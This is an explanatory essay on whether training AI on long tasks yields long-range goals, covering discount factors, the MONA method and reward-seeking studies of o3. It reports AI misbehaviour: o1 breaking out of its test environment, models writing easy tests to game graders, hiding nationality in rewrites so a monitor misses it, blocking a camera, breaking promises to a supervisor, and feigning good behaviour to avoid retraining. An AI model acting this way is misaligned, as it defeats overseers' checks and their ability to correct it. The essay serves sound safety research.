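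Whether a lab holds back also depends on who pays for the damage. Suppose, with invented figures, that a pause would cost a lab $20 million in business lost to rivals and lower the chance of a serious incident by ten percentage points. If the incident would cost the lab $50 million and everyone else $1 billion, the pause saves the lab only $5 million on average, so the lab loses money by pausing, even though the pause saves the lab and everyone else $105 million combined. If the law made the lab pay a fifth of the outside damage, the pause would save it $25 million, and it would hold back whether or not its rivals did. Liability could therefore help without an agreement between competitors, but it works poorly for disasters so large that no company could pay for them.

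Restricting some traits would also cost companies more than restricting others. Giving up autonomy would be expensive because coding customers pay for it, and memory helps to keep users. Limiting planning beyond the current task would cost much less today, because hardly any deployed product makes money from such planning. That would change if someone built an agent that ran real businesses for months at a good profit, and its owners would then resist a ban.

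## Does training on long tasks produce long-range goals?

Few companies have a reason to build an agent that plans years ahead, but they might build one by accident if training a model to finish long tasks also gives it long-range goals. The argument that this will happen has three steps. First, an agent that finishes long tasks must keep pursuing a goal when things go wrong. Second, this persistence must come from the model, not from the software around it. Third, the goal must extend past the end of the task. There is good evidence for persistence, but little evidence for goals that outlast the task.

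### Soares on wanting

In 2023 Nate Soares observed that AIs were bad at long tasks, such as carrying out a large engineering project or writing a series of novels full of foreshadowing, and showed little sign of wanting anything. He claimed these were more or less the same fact.

By "wanting" he means a pattern of behaviour, with no claim about feelings or inner mechanisms. An AI wants an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite obstacles. In this sense, a chess program wants checkmate because it gets there however its opponent plays. Long tasks require this behaviour because things go wrong along the way. While an agent works on the double-charging bug, the test server fails, two explanations turn out to be wrong and a colleague changes the code. An agent that switched goals after each setback would never fix the bug.

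Soares also claims that the target need not be the one the developers trained for. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but humans came to want good food, warmth and admiration, and later invented birth control. A model trained to fix bugs might likewise pursue a mixture of things that usually accompanied fixed bugs in training. If so, a person who tried to shut it down would be another obstacle to getting those things.

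The online supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Soares's book with Yudkowsky, restates the argument that longer tasks require more initiative and that AIs tend to get more driven as training makes them more effective. One of its examples is OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. As Soares would predict, o1 overcame an obstacle, but nothing in the incident suggests it had an aim beyond the task.

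Soares calls the link between long tasks and wanting almost a tautology, which makes it hard to refute but limits what follows from it. "Fix the bug by five o'clock unless the developer says stop" is a target in his sense, and an agent could pursue it stubbornly all afternoon and still stop when told. The alarming conclusion depends on his other claim, about which targets models learn, for which he admits he gives even less argument.

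### Persistence from the harness

One critic replied that most real-world agency would come from the harness, which would prompt the model to plan, criticise the plan, carry it out, summarise the result and start again. The critic thought the model itself could remain about as tool-like as GPT-4. Another reply compared the model to a calculator, which is still a tool when someone builds it into a machine that pursues a goal, even though the whole machine is not a tool.

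The critic gave a 70% chance that by December 2025 AI would write novels that, half the time, blinded judges would rate at least as highly as a random novel from an American bookstore. If that happened, he gave an 85% chance that an AI as tool-like as GPT-4 could do it. Another participant objected that nobody had said how to measure "tool-like", that this was almost the whole disagreement, and that a precise measure would require new science. The critic was willing to let people judge the bet, for instance by polling researchers, but the two sides never agreed on a test.

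Their definitions nonetheless suggest some tests that should move both sides.

| Test | Would favour Soares | Would favour the critic |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the prompts to plan and review | The model still works around obstacles and returns to the task | It drifts or stops until the prompts return |
| Replace the goal halfway through | It keeps steering toward the old goal | It switches at once |
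| Give it unrelated tasks | The same uninstructed aim appears in many of them | Its aims change with each prompt |

On the first test, the long software projects provide mixed evidence. Carlini's compiler agents kept going for two weeks because the harness gave every new session the same written instructions, which supports the critic. But Anthropic could later remove structure from its harness because Opus 4.6 worked coherently for over two hours without it. Models now provide some of the persistence that harnesses used to provide, as Soares would expect.

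The other two tests matter more for safety, but the products in use provide little evidence on them. Agents that run a simulated shop pursue profit for a year, although that goal comes from their prompt.

### How training sets a horizon

Whether a model's goals extend beyond its task may depend on how training assigns reward. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes the actions that led to a good score more likely. Each complete attempt is called an episode. When the score comes only at the end, training has to assign credit to the earlier steps. The simplest method credits every step of a successful attempt, whether or not it helped, so it takes many attempts to reinforce the useful steps more than the others.

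A number between 0 and 1 called the discount factor, γ, sets how much a later reward counts toward an earlier step. Training favours actions that maximise the expected value of

*r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …

where *r*ₖ is the reward *k* steps later. In an endless episode the weights 1, γ, γ² and so on add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is called the effective horizon. Rewards well beyond that many steps have little influence.

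Suppose the agent working on the bug could write a test that reproduces the double charge. The agent loses 1 point for writing the test, then gains 3 points 50 steps later when the test reveals the cause.

| γ | Effective horizon | Value today of the 3 points | Net value of writing the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 0.02 | −0.98 |
| 0.98 | 50 steps | 1.09 | +0.09 |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 1.82 | +0.82 |

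Training with a ten-step horizon discourages the agent from writing the test, even though the test would return three times what the agent puts into it. Writing the test becomes worthwhile at a horizon of about 46 steps.

This horizon is measured in steps, which can take any amount of time, so a modest horizon can cover weeks. The agent that keeps a factory's parts in stock, for example, makes forty calls to a model over 23 days. If a developer trained it on that job with γ at 0.99, then at the first call, a reward due at the last would still count for about two thirds of its full value.

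### Beyond the end of the episode

The discount factor matters only within an episode, because events after the final score can't change it. If the bug-fixing episode ended at step 40, a test whose benefit came at step 50 would add nothing to the score, even with γ at 1. Training on week-long tasks therefore puts direct pressure on a model to develop goals about results within the week, but not about later results.

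But training doesn't penalise longer-term goals either. In Carlsmith's example, a model whose goal is to get gold coins over all time behaves the same for the first ten minutes as one whose goal covers only those ten minutes.

Commercial pressure could also lengthen the episodes. OpenAI trained GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to work across several context windows, so its training presumably rewarded some choices for results that came after a compaction. If a company gave a single score to a month of sessions, the model could be rewarded for writing a note in the first week that helped in the fourth. Training would then reward planning across resets, but only within that month.

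*Reward is not the optimization target* gives another reason not to infer a model's goals from its training settings. The essay argues that common reinforcement learning methods need not produce a reward optimizer, which it defines as an agent that would, for example, reliably choose the reward over eating a pizza. On this view, γ determines which habits training strengthens, and the model need not weigh future rewards at all. A coding agent could learn to write tests that reproduce a bug simply because attempts that included them tended to succeed.

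### MONA: short-sighted training with a supervisor's foresight

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", describes a way to teach far-sighted behaviour with the shortest possible training horizon. Training sets the discount factor γ to 0, so each step gets credit only for its own reward. A supervisor, either a person or another model, adds to that reward a score for how much the step is likely to help later, and must do so without seeing what the step leads to.

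In the bug example, a senior engineer who expects the reproducing test to help might add 2 points to the reward for writing it. Writing the test then has a net value of 1 point, even though γ is 0. The agent learns to write the test, but only the engineer has to predict that it will help later.

MONA is meant to prevent what Farquhar and colleagues call multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent takes several steps that together earn a high score in an undesired way, though no single step would be enough. An agent that gets no credit for later rewards has no incentive to set up such a scheme. Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings.

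In the first experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned reward for correct tests, whether or not they were thorough. With ordinary training, the model learned to write very easy tests, so its code scored well on them but badly on hidden tests. With MONA, its code scored lower on its own tests but higher on the hidden ones. The setup was somewhat artificial because the researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement during training.

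Another Gemini 1.5 Flash model judged invented loan applications. It first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then decided from the rewritten text alone. By design, nationality predicted the right answer every time and cash flow only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to encode nationality in the tone of its rewrites. It described an English applicant's finances more negatively than a Welsh applicant's, although the figures were identical. A monitor checking for mentions of nationality almost never flagged the rewrites. The model trained with MONA scored roughly as high as possible for a model that doesn't use nationality.

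The last setting was a simple grid in which an agent earned a point for pushing a box into a hole and lost 0.01 points for each step. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in. By blocking the camera, the agent could push in a second box, and the extra point offset the penalty for a hundred steps. MONA agents didn't learn to block the camera, while other agents did so more often the more steps they optimised over. Longer horizons also tended to improve performance, especially when the supervisor's predictions were poor.

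The method depends on keeping results out of the approval score. When the researchers had a fixed copy of the model make the loan decision from each summary and scored the summary by the outcome, the coded references to nationality came back.

These experiments show that far-sighted behaviour doesn't require far-sighted training. But they are limited evidence about long tasks, since both language-model settings had only two steps. MONA also doesn't prevent one-step hacks, such as writing code that returns the expected test answers. And it only removes an incentive, so a model may still have aims it picked up elsewhere in training.

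MONA also reduces performance, because a supervisor can't approve of a good idea without recognising that it is good. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", which AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players first took it for a blunder and later judged it brilliant. MONA would probably not have taught AlphaGo to play it. A company that sells bug fixes would lose little if its engineers can judge each step, but one that hopes its agent will find business strategies nobody has thought of would lose much of what it is paying for.

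Farquhar and colleagues advise against using MONA for current systems because they think better monitoring should come first. No company appears to have announced a deployed system trained with MONA. Cursor's training for edit suggestions rewards each suggestion within seconds, which resembles MONA's use of short-term rewards. Unlike MONA, it has no supervisor who scores how useful a suggestion will be later.

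### Reward-seeking during o3's training

A model might also learn to aim at the grader's approval, which researchers call reward-seeking. This is different from reward hacking. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, illustrates the difference with a game-playing AI that spun its boat in circles to collect points. It was reward hacking but not reward-seeking, because it had no concept of a grader. A model that could cheat on a test but holds back because a grader would probably notice is reward-seeking without reward hacking.

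Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that wants the grader's approval behaves just like one that wants to do the job whenever the grader rewards good work. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what models believed. The researchers, mostly from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, worked as follows:

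1. They took two copies of a model and trained each on about 9,000 invented documents, such as news articles and company memos.
2. One copy's documents said that the grader rewards one style of code and that users prefer another. The other copy's documents said the reverse.
3. Both copies then wrote code, with no mention of these preferences in the prompt.
4. The difference between the copies showed whether the model sided with the grader or the users.

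The researchers avoided putting the preferences in the prompt because a capable model might treat them as false or detect that it was being tested. As a check, they applied the method to models they had trained to please a known party. The method identified the right party in most comparisons, though a model trained to please users still favoured the grader on three of four tests.

They then examined four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law. Their choices changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader. But the trend toward the grader was strong on only two of the four main coding tests and mixed on the others.

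In another experiment, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain editing tool, even though it needed the tool to finish the job. The documents said either that the grader rewards finishing the job and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, or the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke it when the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
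|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version broke the promise about as often before learning anything from the documents, so the 87% is close to its normal behaviour. The 9% is more striking because it shows that the model could keep its word and did so mainly when it believed a grader would reward it. A test involving falsified reports gave a similar pattern.

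The effect may not be general. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce it with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after training on automatically checked tasks, but didn't find it. Olmo's training may have differed too much from o3's, or there may have been too little of it. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested.

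The study is good evidence that reinforcement learning can change a model's goals without anyone intending it, but it provides almost no evidence about planning horizons. It compared versions of o3 that had received different amounts of training, and did not compare training on short tasks with training on long ones. A grader's approval also usually arrives when the task ends, so later events needn't matter to a model whose only goal is approval.

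An important exception is a model that seeks approval to protect some other goal, for instance by behaving well so that developers don't retrain it. Its real aim would lie beyond the episode. Højmark and colleagues say that their definition doesn't distinguish this model from one that values approval for its own sake. Both would follow the grader in their tests, but only the model protecting another goal would have a long planning horizon.

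### Why varied training may spread some traits

Companies train their models on many kinds of task, and this variety may itself affect which traits spread. *Physics of RL* explores the idea with a simple model. If a share *p* of a model's attempts at a task involve reasoning about the grader, its expected reward is

*ps* + (1 − *p*)*l*

where *s* is the average reward from reasoning about the grader and *l* is the average reward from everything the model has learned about that particular task. If *s* is larger than *l*, training tends to raise *p*. But practice on the task also raises *l*, and *p* may stop growing if *l* catches up first.

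Varying the training tasks slows this catching up. Suppose a developer can run 10,000 training attempts. With 10 kinds of task, the model gets 1,000 attempts at each, enough to learn many tricks specific to it. With 1,000 kinds, it gets only 10. In both cases, reasoning about the grader can improve over all 10,000 attempts, provided it carries over from one kind of task to another. In simulations, reward-seeking could prevail even when it was very rare at first, as long as training was varied enough. This result depends on assuming that reward-seeking helps on average and carries over at least as well as specific skills do.

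Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Van der Weij and colleagues checked the framework against actual training runs. Researchers could use such measurements to test whether variety helps reward-seeking spread, as the simple model suggests.

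Under the simple model, varied training should also favour planning within the task, careful note-taking, checking one's work and recovering from mistakes, since these help with almost any long task. Planning for what happens after the final score earns no reward in any environment, so it could spread only along with a trait that does, such as a general determination to get things done that has no built-in end point. This is possible, and close to what Soares expects, but the argument about variety doesn't show that it happens.

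The effect of longer tasks is still an open question. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) lists reinforcement learning on longer-horizon tasks among the trends whose influence on models Apollo wants to study. A direct experiment would train copies of one model on similar work in episodes of an hour, a day and a week, using the same total compute. Each copy would then choose between doing slightly better on its current task and improving something that happens after the task is scored, without being told to care about either. If copies trained on longer episodes gave up more performance on the current task for the later result, that would be evidence that long tasks produce long-range goals. If they planned further ahead only within the task, they would have learned to plan only as far ahead as training rewarded.
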